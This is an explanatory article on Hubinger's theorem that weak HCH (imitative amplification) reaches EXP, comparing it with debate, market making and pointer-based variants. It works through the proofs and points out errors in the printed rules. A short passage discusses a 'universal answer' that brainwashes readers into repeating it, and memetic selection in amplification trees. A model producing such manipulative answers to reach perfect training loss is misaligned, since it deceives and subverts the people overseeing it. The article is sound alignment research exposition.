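# Hubinger's "Weak HCH accesses EXP" and the theoretical reach of amplification

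## What are HCH and amplification, and how is their power measured?

"Weak HCH accesses EXP" is a theorem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want. Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published it in July 2020 on the Alignment Forum, a research website. HCH is an imaginary organisation of people who each have little time but can delegate to one another. EXP is the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. According to the theorem, such an organisation could in principle answer every question in EXP even if its members passed each other only short written notes.

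People usually train AI systems by showing them good answers or by grading the answers they produce. Neither method works when a question is so hard that the person can't find or recognise a good answer. Amplification is a proposal to get around this by letting the person consult the model while working on the question, then training the model on the person's answer.

### Humans consulting HCH

Paul Christiano, the researcher behind amplification, described HCH in January 2016 and reposted the text in 2018. He imagines a man called Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult it. So Hugh in effect consults a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".

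Suppose Hugh can compare only two holiday destinations at a time and wants the best of 1,024. He splits the list in half, asks two copies of himself to each find the best place in one half, and compares their answers. Each copy does the same with its own half. The resulting tree has ten layers and 1,023 Hughs, each making one comparison. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by Ought, a research organisation that studied how people break tasks into parts, describes a finite version of HCH that caps the total number of calls to further humans; HCH itself has no cap.

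Christiano offered HCH as the best precise definition he had of a person's "enlightened judgment", while granting that it had plenty of problems.

In weak HCH, questions and answers are plain text short enough for one human to read and write. In strong HCH, messages may also contain pointers, which are short references to data. A human can pass on or open a pointer without reading all the data it refers to.

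### Training a model towards HCH

Nobody can build an infinite tree of people, so the proposal is to train a model that behaves like one. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which a human H answers a question with access to a model M. Imitative amplification means repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M). As M improves, H gives better answers with its help, and those answers become M's new training targets. H doesn't have to answer every question, because M can replace H a fixed share of the time.

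The loss function (the quantity that training pushes down) makes the link to HCH exact. Write H(q, M) for the answer H gives to question q when able to consult M. Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, takes the loss to be

L = −E[ log Pr( M answers q with H(q, M) ) ],

an average over a distribution that gives every possible question some weight. The loss falls to zero only if M(q) = H(q, M) for every q. But a machine whose answers are the ones H would give when consulting that same machine is just Christiano's definition over again. M has then reached a fixed point, where further rounds of amplification and training change nothing, and that fixed point is HCH.

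Hubinger notes that imitative amplification reaches HCH only with infinite training data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. HCH is therefore an ideal limit, which a trained model will only approximate.

### Turing machines and complexity classes

Hubinger uses Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, to measure how much the ideal could do. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol from a finite alphabet. A head sits over one cell, and the machine is always in one of finitely many states. In each step, the machine reads the symbol under the head and looks up that symbol and its current state in a fixed table. It then writes a symbol, moves the head by at most one cell and enters a new state, as the table specifies. It halts when it enters a state marked "accept" or "reject".

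A Turing machine that checks whether a string contains an even number of 1s needs only two working states, "even so far" and "odd so far". It moves right, switches state at every 1, and accepts or rejects at the first blank cell. Turing machines look simple, but they can run anything an ordinary computer can, with at most a polynomial slowdown.

Complexity classes sort yes-or-no questions by how the resources a machine needs to answer them grow with the input length n. A polynomial amount is at most some fixed power of n, such as n³. When n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ has 31 digits.

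| Class | Which questions belong to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Those an algorithm settles in polynomial time | Do these prices add up to more than 500 euros? |
| NP | Those where a "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time | Can these wedding guests sit at ten tables with no two enemies together? (The seating plan is the proof.) |
| PSPACE | Those an algorithm settles in polynomial memory, however long it runs | Does the first player win this game of Go with perfect play, if the game must end within n² moves? |
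| EXP | Those an algorithm settles in exponential time | Can White force a win from this position on an n-by-n chessboard, with no limit on the number of moves? |
| NEXP | Those where a "yes" has a proof of exponential length that an algorithm can check in exponential time | Can these patterned tiles cover a square floor with all edges matching, if the length of its side is a number with n digits? |
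| R | Those an algorithm settles with certainty, with no limit on time or memory | Does this program stop within N steps, where N is a tower of n powers of two? |

Each class contains the ones above it. The step from PSPACE to EXP is the least obvious. A machine confined to polynomially many cells has only exponentially many configurations (combinations of state, head position and tape contents), and it loops forever if it repeats one. So if it halts, it does so within exponential time. Theorists expect every class in the table to be strictly larger than the one before it, and they have proved that EXP is strictly larger than P. Questions that no algorithm settles in all cases, such as whether a given program ever stops, lie outside R.

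### The test that came from debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the idea of rating a training method by a complexity class. In debate, two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each system gains by exposing the other's errors.

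To find out what such a game could achieve at best, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm H that outputs one bit, true or false. They give the debaters unlimited computing power and ask which questions get correct answers under optimal play.

With no debate, H answers the question q alone, and the method can solve problems in P. This corresponds to supervised learning, where a model copies the answers it sees. If a model may make one statement x before H decides, the answer is "yes" exactly when there is an x that H accepts, written ∃x H(q, x). The method can then solve problems in NP. This corresponds to reinforcement learning, where a model finds solutions that it could not have copied from the judge but that the judge can recognise.

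With an opponent added, Alice says x, Bob replies y, and H decides. Alice wins with best play if ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), that is, if she has a statement that wins against every reply. The paper's example is choosing a holiday. Alice names a destination, Bob names a better one if there is one, and H compares the two, so Alice can be sure of winning only by naming the best place. Questions of the form ∃x ∀y make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of classes that starts with P and NP and gains a level with each further statement. If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE.

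The proof of this last claim, Theorem 1 in the paper, takes two sentences, because a textbook result does most of the work. For every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time H and a polynomial number of rounds such that the answer to q is "yes" exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

is true. Let Alice choose the values after each ∃ and Bob the values after each ∀. If the formula is true, Alice has a reply to everything Bob can do. If it is false, Bob has a reply to everything Alice can do. Either way the winner under optimal play reveals the answer, and all H does is plug in the chosen values and evaluate.

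The formula comes from a machine that uses polynomial memory, so each of its configurations can be written as a string of polynomial length. The machine gets from configuration a to configuration b in 2ᵗ steps if there exists a midpoint m such that, for each of the two halves (a to m, and m to b), it covers that half in 2ᵗ⁻¹ steps. Alice chooses the midpoint ("there exists"), and Bob chooses which half to check ("for each"). After t rounds a single step remains, which H can check against the machine's table. The run has at most exponentially many steps, so t is polynomial.

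The paper's worked example is counting the primes below 2ⁿ. H can test one number for primality in polynomial time, but there are 2ⁿ numbers to test. In the debate, Alice states the total and splits it into a count for the lower half of the range and a count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the two counts is also false, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that count the same way, and they repeat this until one number is left.

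With n = 4, the true answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice claims seven. She might correctly give four primes below 8, then give three from 8 to 15, which is one too many. Bob picks the upper half. Alice gives one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob picks 12 to 15. She gives one prime for the pair 12 and 13 and one for the pair 14 and 15. Bob picks 14 and 15, so Alice must name one of them as prime, and H finds a factor. Four rounds are enough for 16 numbers, and a hundred would be enough for 2¹⁰⁰. H only has to add, subtract and test one number.

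PSPACE is also the upper limit for this kind of debate, because an algorithm can work through the tree of all possible debates one branch at a time, keeping only the current branch in memory. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, prove that a judge who reads only about log n bits of the question and the debate can still decide everything in PSPACE. Alice writes out the judge's computation and Bob points to the step where it goes wrong, so the judge checks only that step, though the debate itself may still be long.

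Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only" and do not expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. They conclude from the theorem that human supervision need not be the bottleneck, at least in theory, and that the limits would lie in the models and our ability to train them.

### What it means to access a class

Hubinger turned this argument about debate into a test for any training method. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* makes three assumptions. The first is that H is a polynomial-time algorithm that can solve any problem in P and nothing beyond. The second is that the models are as powerful as they need to be. The third is that H can consult the model M during training, and only the time H spends writing a question and reading the reply counts toward H's running time, however long M would need to compute the reply.

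A method accesses a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, H has a strategy that leads every optimally trained M to answer every instance correctly. A strategy is a rule for what H does with each question it might receive, and H may use a different strategy for each problem.

The word "every" before "optimally trained M" excludes strategies that would let a wrong model achieve perfect loss. Suppose H answered question q by asking M the same question and repeating its reply. Any answer would then satisfy M(q) = H(q, M), so training would not favor the right one.

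The definition guarantees that the answer is correct *at the optimum*, not that H can check it. The judge in the prime-counting debate sees one path through an enormous tree and learns, say, that 15 is not prime. That tells the judge something about the total only because Bob never points to the wrong half. If Bob mistakenly challenges a true count even once, Alice's false total stands. In amplification, H likewise combines M's replies with no independent way of knowing that they are right. Under the same assumptions, a polynomial-time judge can directly check answers only to questions in NP.

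By this standard, imitating H when H has no model to consult accesses only P, so any power amplification has beyond P comes from consulting the model. Irving and colleagues had expected amplification to be about as strong as debate, since one can define PSPACE through either games of polynomial length or recursion of polynomial depth.

Hubinger's first results agreed. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, posted on 16 July 2020, gave PSPACE as a lower bound for imitative amplification with weak HCH and proved a lower bound of EXP for another method, market making. In market making, one model predicts what a human will end up believing, and a second model looks for arguments that would change the prediction. A better strategy for H could still raise these bounds. A reader soon sketched a proof in the comments that weak HCH also reaches EXP, and Hubinger replied that he was already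 preparing his own, adapted from the market-making argument. He published it on 22 July as "Weak HCH accesses EXP".

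## How can humans with limited time answer exponentially hard questions?

Hubinger's proof for EXP builds on his earlier proof for PSPACE. In both, the humans together simulate a Turing machine, each doing a tiny part of the work. The proofs differ in how much of the machine's tape one human has to read.

### Passing on the whole tape

For any problem in PSPACE, there is a Turing machine T that solves it in polynomial memory. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* gives H a strategy with two rules. Given the original question p, H asks M what T will answer from its starting position, and repeats the reply. A question about a position has the form p:s:L:x:R, where s is T's state, x is the symbol under the head, and L and R are the tape to the left and right of the head. Given such a question, H works out one step of T by hand. If T accepts or rejects, H reports that. Otherwise, H asks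 M about the new position and repeats the reply.

Suppose T is the machine that checks for an even number of 1s, and its tape holds 1011. After one step, the question is about "odd so far : 1 : 0 : 11". H sees that the head is on a 0, moves it right without changing state, and asks M about "odd so far : 10 : 1 : 1". An optimal M answers exactly as H would, so this amounts to passing the question to another copy of H. The third copy after this one reaches the blank at the end in state "odd so far" and answers "reject", and each earlier copy then gives the same answer.

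Each H looks up one entry in T's table and copies out p and the tape, which takes polynomial time because the tape is short. The answers are correct by induction on the number of steps T has left. If T is about to halt, H gets the answer from the table. Otherwise, H passes on a question in which T has one fewer step left.

The line of people may be exponentially long, since a machine with polynomial memory can run for exponential time. The test allows this because it limits only the time each H spends. The strategy does not reach EXP, however, because a machine that runs for exponential time can fill exponentially many tape cells, and no H could read or copy a message of that length.

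### Asking about one cell at one time

Instead of asking for the whole tape, H can ask what one cell holds at one time step and get back a single symbol. This is enough because each step of T depends only on the state and the symbol under the head, and changes at most one cell.

The question is short too. Say that n = 10 and T runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Its tape could fill up to 2¹⁰⁰ cells, but the number of its last step is

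1,267,650,600,228,229,401,496,703,205,376,

which has 31 digits and fits on a line. In general, a number as large as 2 to the power nᵏ has only about nᵏ binary digits. The strategy depends on T halting within exponential time for exactly this reason. If T ran for 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, the step numbers themselves would be too long to write down.

H starts by computing f, an upper bound on the number of steps T can take on an input of length n. Hubinger uses a formula of the form c₁ + c₂·e^(c₃·n^c₄), with constants that suit the problem, but any exponential bound that H can compute quickly would do. H then deals with questions of five forms, in which i is a number of steps and j is a position relative to the head, positive to the right and negative to the left.

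| Question | Meaning | What H asks M | What H returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Is the answer to the problem yes? | p:f | "Accept" or "reject", whichever state M reports |
| p:0 | What are the state and the symbol under the head at the start? | Nothing | The starting state and a blank |
| p:i | What are they after i steps? | p:i−1, p:i−1:−1 and p:i−1:1 | The state and symbol that T's table leads to |
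| p:0:j | What symbol is j cells from the head at the start? | Nothing | A blank |
| p:i:j | What symbol is j cells from the head after i steps? | p:i−1, to work out the head's move h, then p:i−1:j+h | The symbol in M's last reply |

For p:i, H needs the symbols on both sides of the head because the head may move onto either of them. If T has already halted, H leaves the state unchanged.

The rule for p:i:j adds h to j because distances from the head change when the head moves. If the head has just moved one cell to the right, then h = 1, and a cell that is now two to the left of the head (j = −2) was one to its left before the move (j + h = −1). If j + h = 0, the head was on that cell before the move, so Hubinger has H take the symbol from M's answer to p:i−1.

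This takes H little work. H asks at most three questions, each made of p and one or two numbers. The step number never exceeds f. The distance j starts at 1 or −1 and changes by at most one each time the step number falls by one, so it also stays within f. M's replies contain at most a state and a symbol, whose length doesn't depend on n. H only has to copy, add, subtract and look things up in a table.

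The imaginary organisation is far larger than the PSPACE relay, however. Someone answering p:i consults three people, two of whom must find out what happened at the head one step earlier. The number of people therefore at least roughly doubles with every step of T, and for 2¹⁰⁰ steps it exceeds 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰. Nearly all of them repeat someone else's work, since there are only about 2²⁰¹ different questions to ask.

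### Why the answers are correct

The proof again uses induction, this time on the step number. The claim for step i is that M gives the right answer to p:i, and to p:i:j for every j. At step 0, H can give the right answers without consulting anyone.

If M's answers about step i−1 are correct, an H who receives p:i learns T's true state at that step and the true symbols under and beside the head. T's table then gives the new state. The new symbol under the head is the left neighbour if the head moves left, the right neighbour if it moves right, and the symbol T has just written if it stays where it is.

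A human H who receives p:i:j knows how far the head moved, and can work out where the cell was relative to the head before the move. If the head was on a different cell, the Turing machine T can't have changed this one, so it still holds its old symbol. If the head was on this cell, the cell now holds whatever T wrote.

An optimal M gives the same answers as H, so M's answer for step i is also correct. Repeating the argument shows the same for every step up to f. T has halted by step f, so the state M outputs for that step is the correct answer to p.

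Hubinger didn't write this induction out. The market making proof in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* contains nearly the same rules, and that post calls the induction "pretty straightforward but also very tedious". The later post, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, refers back to that one.

### Eisenstat's version with fixed addresses

Sam Eisenstat sketched a proof in the comments on the first post, and Hubinger thanks him for help with part of the published proof. Eisenstat numbers the tape cells so that each keeps its address when the head moves. H then needs two kinds of question: whether a given cell holds a given symbol after a given number of steps, and whether the head is on a given cell at that time. If T runs for at most about 2 to the power c·nᵏ steps, the length of both kinds of question is proportional to nᵏ. Each answer follows from a fixed number of answers about earlier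 times, and H can answer questions about time 0 directly.

To find out what cell x holds after t steps, H asks where the head was one step earlier. If the head was somewhere else, the cell hasn't changed, so H asks what the cell held at that earlier step. If the head was on cell x, H asks for T's state and the symbol in the cell at that earlier step, then looks up what T wrote.

These questions have to include the machine's state. The University of Massachusetts lecture notes *Alternation* record it in the cell under the head, as is standard. One kind of question is then enough, because the contents of cells x−1, x and x+1 at one moment determine the contents of cell x at the next. The notes show the whole run as a table with a row for each time and a column for each cell. The input fills the start of row 0, and H never sees more than a few squares of the table.

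### A machine small enough to run by hand

Hubinger doesn't try the rules on an example. The machine below isn't his, and neither are the two corrections that follow from it. It starts on a blank tape, with its head on cell 0 and in state A:

- In state A on a blank, it writes 1, moves right and enters state B.
- In state B on a blank, it moves left and enters state C.
- In state C, it accepts if it reads 1 and rejects if it reads a blank.

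The machine writes a 1, steps off it, steps back and checks that the 1 is still there. It should accept:

| Steps taken | State | Head on | Cell 0 | Cell 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | cell 0 | blank | blank |
| 1 | B | cell 1 | 1 | blank |
| 2 | C | cell 0 | 1 | blank |
| 3 | accept | cell 0 | 1 | blank |

With Eisenstat's addresses, the person asked for the state after three steps asks for the state and the head's position after two. The replies are C and cell 0, so this person then asks what cell 0 held after two steps.

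Whoever gets that question finds that the head was on cell 1 after one step. The second step therefore can't have changed cell 0, so they ask the next person what cell 0 held after one step. That person finds that the head started on cell 0, in state A, reading a blank. According to the table, the machine then writes 1. The answer "1" goes back up the chain to the first person, who looks up state C on a 1 and reports "accept".

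Hubinger's rules, as printed, give the opposite answer. The error occurs at p:1:−1, the question of what lies one cell to the left of the head after one step. The head has just moved right, so h = 1 and j + h = 0. In this case, the rule has H take the symbol from M's answer to p:0. But that answer gives the symbol from before the machine wrote its 1, so H returns a blank.

| Question | Rules as printed | Rules with the correction |
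|---|---|---|
| p:0 | A, blank | A, blank |
| p:1 | B, blank | B, blank |
| p:1:−1 | blank | 1 |
| p:2 | C, blank | C, 1 |
| State in the answer to p:3 | reject | accept |

To correct the rule, H should return the symbol that T *writes* when j + h = 0. The induction above also requires this. H already has the state and the old symbol from M's answer to p:i−1, so it can look up the new symbol in T's table without asking another question. The error is in the part of the argument that Hubinger left out as tedious, and it may only be a mistake in notation.

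The other problem is that the rules never put the input on the tape. H answers both p:0 and p:0:j with a blank, whatever p is. If the rules were followed literally, T would run the same way on every input, and a machine that counts the 1s in its input would never find any.

There are two easy ways to fix this. The input is part of p, so H can read its symbols from p when answering p:0 and p:0:j. Or H can give T extra states that first write the input onto the blank tape and return the head to the start, and increase f to allow for the extra steps. Hubinger may have intended something like this, because the PSPACE proof also starts T on an empty tape. With either fix and the corrected symbol, H's work remains polynomial and the induction works, so the theorem holds.

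### Why the questions must not go in circles

The induction also requires that only one M satisfy M(q) = H(q, M), which HCH in general does not guarantee. In the comments on Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), the user cousin_it objected that the process probably has many fixed points, some of which might be weird. One might be a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Every copy of Hugh would then return it because the copies he consulted did, and M would have perfect loss.

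Christiano agreed that HCH isn't uniquely defined when the questions aren't well-founded, meaning a chain of questions can go on forever. Fixing what H does still leaves a whole class of solutions. If one of them is bad, he wrote, someone has to rule it out, and he wouldn't count on a training method to find the right one by itself. Hubinger has a related worry about "memetic selection", in which answers would spread through the tree because they prompt people to repeat them. He hopes to prevent it by controlling what the humans do.

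The problem can arise without brainwashing. If H answers "Is this bridge safe?" by asking M whether an engineer would call it safe, and answers the second question by asking M whether the bridge is safe, M can consistently say yes to both or no to both. If H also reversed one of the two replies, no pair of definite answers would be consistent.

Theorists met the same difficulty long before HCH. In *Alternation* (1981), Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer studied an imaginary machine that can split into several processes, each of which reports "accept" or "reject" to the process that created it. Because some processes may run forever, the paper starts every position with a third label, meaning an incomplete computation. A position's label changes only when the labels of the positions it leads to determine the answer, so positions that just wait for one another keep the third label. Amplification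 has no such default, since an M that fills a loop with any consistent answer has equally low loss.

H's strategy therefore has to avoid loops. Another commenter on Christiano's post, Richard Kennaway, suggested that Hugh should only ask questions that are "smaller" than the one he received, in some well-ordered sense. He doubted that this would gain much, because Hugh would get the same answer he could have reached alone, only faster. For EXP, he is right that a single H with exponential time and enough paper could run T alone. But the theorem gives H only polynomial time, so being able to ask questions makes a large difference.

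The step number supplies the order that Kennaway asked for. The question p leads to p:f, and each question about step i then leads only to questions about step i−1. A chain starting from p therefore contains at most f + 2 people, and the last of them consults nobody. That person's answer doesn't depend on M, so M can match it in only one way. This leaves only one possible answer to each question about step 1, then to each question about step 2, and so on up to p. A universal answer can't arise, because people at step 0 don't read any replies.

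The PSPACE strategy has no such countdown, so a question could describe a tape and state from which T would run forever, and M could give either answer without any loss. This is harmless because T halts from its real starting position and p never leads to such a question.

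## Why does HCH get further than debate, and what would pointers add?

Along with his proof for weak HCH, Hubinger raised two related proposals from PSPACE to EXP. His updated list looks like this:

| Proposal | How training works | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | The model copies the answers H gives without help. | P |
| Debate | Two models argue and H picks the winner. | PSPACE |
| Market making | One model predicts H's final answer, while another looks for arguments that change the prediction. | EXP |
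| Imitative amplification with weak HCH | The model copies the answers H gives after exchanging short texts with it. | EXP |
| Approval-based amplification | H consults the model, then scores its answers, and the model learns to score highly. | EXP |
| Recursive reward modelling | Models trained on simpler tasks help H evaluate the results of a new model, which learns to earn good evaluations. | EXP |
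| Debate with cross-examination | A debater can also question a copy of the opponent that hasn't seen the rest of the debate. | NEXP |
| Imitative amplification with strong HCH | The model copies H's answers, and messages may contain pointers. | R |
| Market making with pointers | Market making, with pointers in the arguments and predictions. | R |

Hubinger proves only lower bounds, but imitation can't exceed P and debate can't exceed PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) also notes the PSPACE limit.

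### From copying answers to scoring them

In approval-based amplification, H scores M's answers instead of writing answers for M to copy. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger has H use the weak HCH strategy to get its own answer, H(q, M), then deduct points according to the distance between that and M's answer. If the strategy gives "C, 1" and M answered "C, blank", M loses points. Only an M that matches H on every question gets the top score, so the optimum is the same as when M copies H's answers, and the EXP proof carries over. H must be able to compute the distance in polynomial time, which is easy because the questions and answers are short.

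*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed recursive reward modelling for tasks whose results people can't evaluate alone. One of its examples is a model that writes fantasy novels. Other models, trained on simpler tasks, summarise the plot and check the spelling so that a person can rate a novel without reading all of it. A reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the novelist model learns to maximise the predicted rating.

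Hubinger applies his proof to the simplest case of recursive reward modelling, in which the model's only action is to answer one question. A perfect reward model gives the same score as H, so if H scores by distance, this is approval-based amplification again. Hubinger unrolls the limit of recursive reward modelling into a tree like HCH. He calls it a very open question whether that tree is aligned, and the method's place in the list reflects only how hard a question it could answer.

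Market making reaches EXP slightly differently. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) describes it as a variant of debate in which H answers after reading arguments from a second model, Adv. The first model, M, trains on that answer, and the developers discard Adv after training. In Hubinger's proof, H listens to an argument about step i of the Turing machine only if it cites M's predictions for step i−1 and applies the machine's table correctly. Adv can therefore overturn any wrong prediction whose predecessors are right, so M's predictions are stable only if they are all correct. Adv can also name a step by which the machine has halted, so H doesn't have to compute the bound f.

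Cross-examination helps because a debater can't adapt an answer to questions it hasn't seen. Suppose Alice claims that certain patterned tiles can cover an enormous floor. Bob can ask one copy of Alice which tile lies on some square, and another copy which tile lies on the square next to it. If all the copies answer from one arrangement and no correct arrangement exists, two neighbouring tiles must clash, and Bob can ask about those two. H only has to compare their edges. In an ordinary debate, Alice would hear both questions and could choose the second tile to fit the first.

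### How depth separates debate from HCH

A debate can have only polynomially many turns, because H has to read the transcript. In HCH, each person sees only one question and a few replies, so the chain of questions can be exponentially long, as it is in the EXP strategy.

Debate needs few turns because Alice can halve a long computation by stating the machine's whole tape at the midpoint. That works if the machine uses polynomial memory. If the tape is exponentially long, Alice can state only a few cells at a time, which isn't enough. Information can travel one cell per step in either direction, so a cell's contents after t steps may depend on t + 1 cells at the halfway point. If H goes back a single step, the contents depend on only three cells. The EXP strategy therefore works backwards one step at a time, which makes the chain as long as the computation.

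Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved a general theorem about this trade-off in *Alternation*. When a process in their imaginary machine splits, its state determines whether it accepts if at least one of the new processes accepts or only if all of them do. Alice's choices in a debate correspond to "at least one", and Bob's to "all". Such machines solve exactly the problems in PSPACE if every chain of processes has polynomial length, and exactly those in EXP if the chains can be longer but each process has only polynomial memory.

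The EXP half of their proof is close to Hubinger's. To check that a cell holds a certain symbol at time t, a process guesses the nearby symbols at time t−1, then splits into processes that check each guess. Each process needs only enough memory for a time, an address and a few symbols. In Hubinger's proof, H can ask M for the symbols instead of guessing them.

Debate could reach EXP as well if it could run for exponentially many turns and H looked only at the current position, as a referee might judge an endless game of chess from the board alone. So the difference between the two proposals lies in the depth they permit:

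| Depth | Debate | Weak HCH |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number k | Level k of the polynomial hierarchy | P |
| Polynomial | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Exponential | H can't read the transcript | EXP |

At a fixed depth, debate is stronger than weak HCH, which then involves only polynomially many people with polynomial time each, so a single polynomial-time algorithm could do all their work. Irving and colleagues point out that in the holiday example, a debate never needs more than two statements, while an amplification tree gets deeper as the list of destinations grows. Recursive reward modelling resembles debate here, since its models search for results that H will rate highly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* compares k levels of recursion to a formula with k alternating quantifiers ("there exists" and "for all").

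At polynomial depth, HCH and debate have the same reach. To evaluate a formula ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ …, H can ask M about it twice, once with x₀ set to true and once with x₀ set to false, and combine the answers. Each further level fixes one more variable. This covers all of PSPACE, and HCH can't go beyond it at polynomial depth, for the same reason that debate can't. Irving still listed amplification at PSPACE after Hubinger's posts, perhaps because he had polynomial depth in mind.

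Depth matters in the same way for language models that call themselves. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) analyses a model that can hand a subtask to a copy of itself with a fresh context (the text it can attend to) and get back only the answer. With contexts of polynomial length, such models can solve everything in EXP, but they may need exponentially deep recursion. With constant depth they reach only PSPACE, and even that depends on tail recursion, in which the caller does nothing after the call except pass on the reply, as in Hubinger's PSPACE relay.

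### How many rounds of training this takes

Amplification builds up depth during training. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested it on five algorithmic tasks, using a hand-written program in place of the human. In one task, the model had to find where an item ends up after k applications of the same shuffle, for k below 64. The program splits the question in half. To find the result of 20 shuffles, it asks the model where the item is after 10, then where 10 more would take it from there.

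The model quickly learned to handle two or three shuffles, because the program can work those out alone. Questions about four to seven shuffles depend on those answers, and questions about eight to fifteen depend on the answers for four to seven. Five levels are enough for any number of shuffles below 64.

The EXP strategy can't halve its questions, so M must learn the answers about each step of the computation before it can learn those about the next. If each round of training adds one level of depth, a computation with 2¹⁰⁰ steps needs about 2¹⁰⁰ rounds, which would take about 40 billion trillion years at one round per second. PSPACE problems need only polynomially many rounds if H fixes one variable at a time, though Hubinger's own strategy for PSPACE would also need exponentially many.

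A real model might learn faster than this schedule by generalising from early steps to later ones. Christiano and colleagues stress that the trained model has no recursive structure and may solve a task in a completely different way from the human. But the theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning, because it describes M at the optimum, however long training takes to get there.

### What EXP adds

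The EXP result also avoids an unproven assumption. Debate beats plain imitation only if PSPACE is larger than P, which nobody has proved as of December 2026. The time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns first proved in 1965, shows that EXP is larger than P.

The argument relies on asking a program about itself. The question is whether a given program fails to accept its own text within 2ⁿ steps, where n is the length of the text. An algorithm can answer this in exponential time by running the program for up to 2ⁿ steps. Suppose that a program D could always answer it in polynomial time. Adding enough unused text to D makes n large enough that D finishes within 2ⁿ steps when run on its own text. If D accepts its own text, the correct answer was "no", and if D rejects it, the correct answer was "yes". D is wrong either way, so no program can always answer the question in polynomial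 time.

EXP is larger than P, so weak HCH can answer questions that H can't answer alone, whatever the relation between P and PSPACE. It's less certain that weak HCH is more powerful than debate. PSPACE must be larger than P, or EXP larger than PSPACE, or both. Theorists expect both, but if PSPACE equals EXP, weak HCH and debate are equally powerful.

### Why weak HCH stops at EXP

Hubinger leaves open whether a better strategy could take weak HCH past EXP. No strategy can, as long as every chain of questions ends and a single polynomial in the length of the *first* question bounds the length of every message. The argument below, which Hubinger doesn't give, adapts *Alternation*'s argument about machines with limited memory.

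Suppose the first question has n characters and no message may have more than nᵏ. The number of possible questions, N, is then exponential. An algorithm can make a table with a row for each question and a blank space for its answer. It goes down the table and works out what H would do with each question, taking M's replies from the table. If H needs a reply that is still blank, the algorithm skips that row for now.

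The first pass fills in every question that H can answer without help. Later passes fill in the questions that depend on those, until the algorithm answers the original question. Each useful pass fills at least one row, so there are at most N useful passes, each over N rows. N² is still exponential, and H's work on each row takes only polynomial time apart from the lookups. So every problem that weak HCH can solve under these conditions is in EXP.

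The tree's size doesn't matter, because the table needs only one row for each distinct question. Yang and colleagues prove a similar limit for AI systems that call themselves. If each call stores at most L symbols, the system can solve only problems solvable in time exponential in L, provided its component models and tools stay within similar bounds.

Chains must end because loops could make M solve a puzzle. H could accept whatever tile M gives for each square of an enormous floor, but contradict M's reply to a further question whenever two neighbouring tiles clash. Only an M whose replies formed a correct tiling would have perfect loss. Finding such a tiling is a NEXP-type problem, and the table method wouldn't find one because it would leave those rows blank forever.

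The limit on length matters just as much. If H's time could grow with the length of each question H receives, each person could read a whole tape, carry out one step, and pass on a tape one cell longer. Nobody would exceed polynomial time in the length of their own question, but after enough people the tape could be any length. The PSPACE relay would then work for every machine that halts, so weak HCH would access R without pointers. In his market-making proof, Hubinger blocks this by having H give an empty answer to any input too long to read.

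### How pointers get to R

Ought shows why pointers are useful with the example of sorting a million-element list, which is too long to give to the first person as plain text. With pointers, the question can be "sort [list]", where the brackets mark a pointer to the list. Whoever opens the pointer might find one element and a pointer to the rest.

A Turing machine's tape can have the same form. Suppose the tape holds 1011 and the head is on the 0. One pointer leads to the cells on the left of the head and another to the cells on the right. To move the head right, H opens the right-hand pointer and finds a 1, which is now under the head, and a pointer to the cells beyond it. H then makes a new left-hand entry containing the 0 and the old left-hand pointer. Moving the head takes the same effort whether the tape has four cells or 2¹⁰⁰.

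Ought had already observed that recursion with pointers can carry out any computation. Its taxonomy suggests storing the tape as a doubly linked list, where each entry points to both neighbours, and giving each person one step to perform. Hubinger's proof for strong HCH uses the same idea. It replaces the written-out tape in his PSPACE relay with pointers, so the tape no longer has to be short. The same induction on the number of steps left then works for any machine that halts, so strong HCH accesses R. In the similar proof for market making with pointers, Adv describes one step of the machine and cites M's prediction for the position that follows.

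No version of HCH in which every chain of questions ends could get beyond R, since a computer with enough time and memory could do everyone's work. But the relay is as long as the machine's run, so if training adds one level per round, it could take far more than exponentially many rounds. Irving also doubts that R is the right answer for market making with pointers once practical obstacles are taken into account.

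People use "strong HCH" to mean different things. Hubinger means that messages can contain pointers to text, which may contain further pointers. Ought associates the name with follow-up messages, where a person keeps a pointer to someone they have consulted and can continue the conversation. Others describe people who talk directly to one another and share a memory they can all read and change. Hubinger's proof requires only pointers to text.

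## Does the theorem say anything about real people and real models?

In the 2020 comments on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, one reader argued that reaching a very large complexity class was bad news for a training method. Nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, the reader said, but optimally trained HCH and debate models would solve such problems, so nobody can build those models either. The existing arguments for the safety of these methods describe optimally trained models, so they wouldn't show that the models people actually build are safe.

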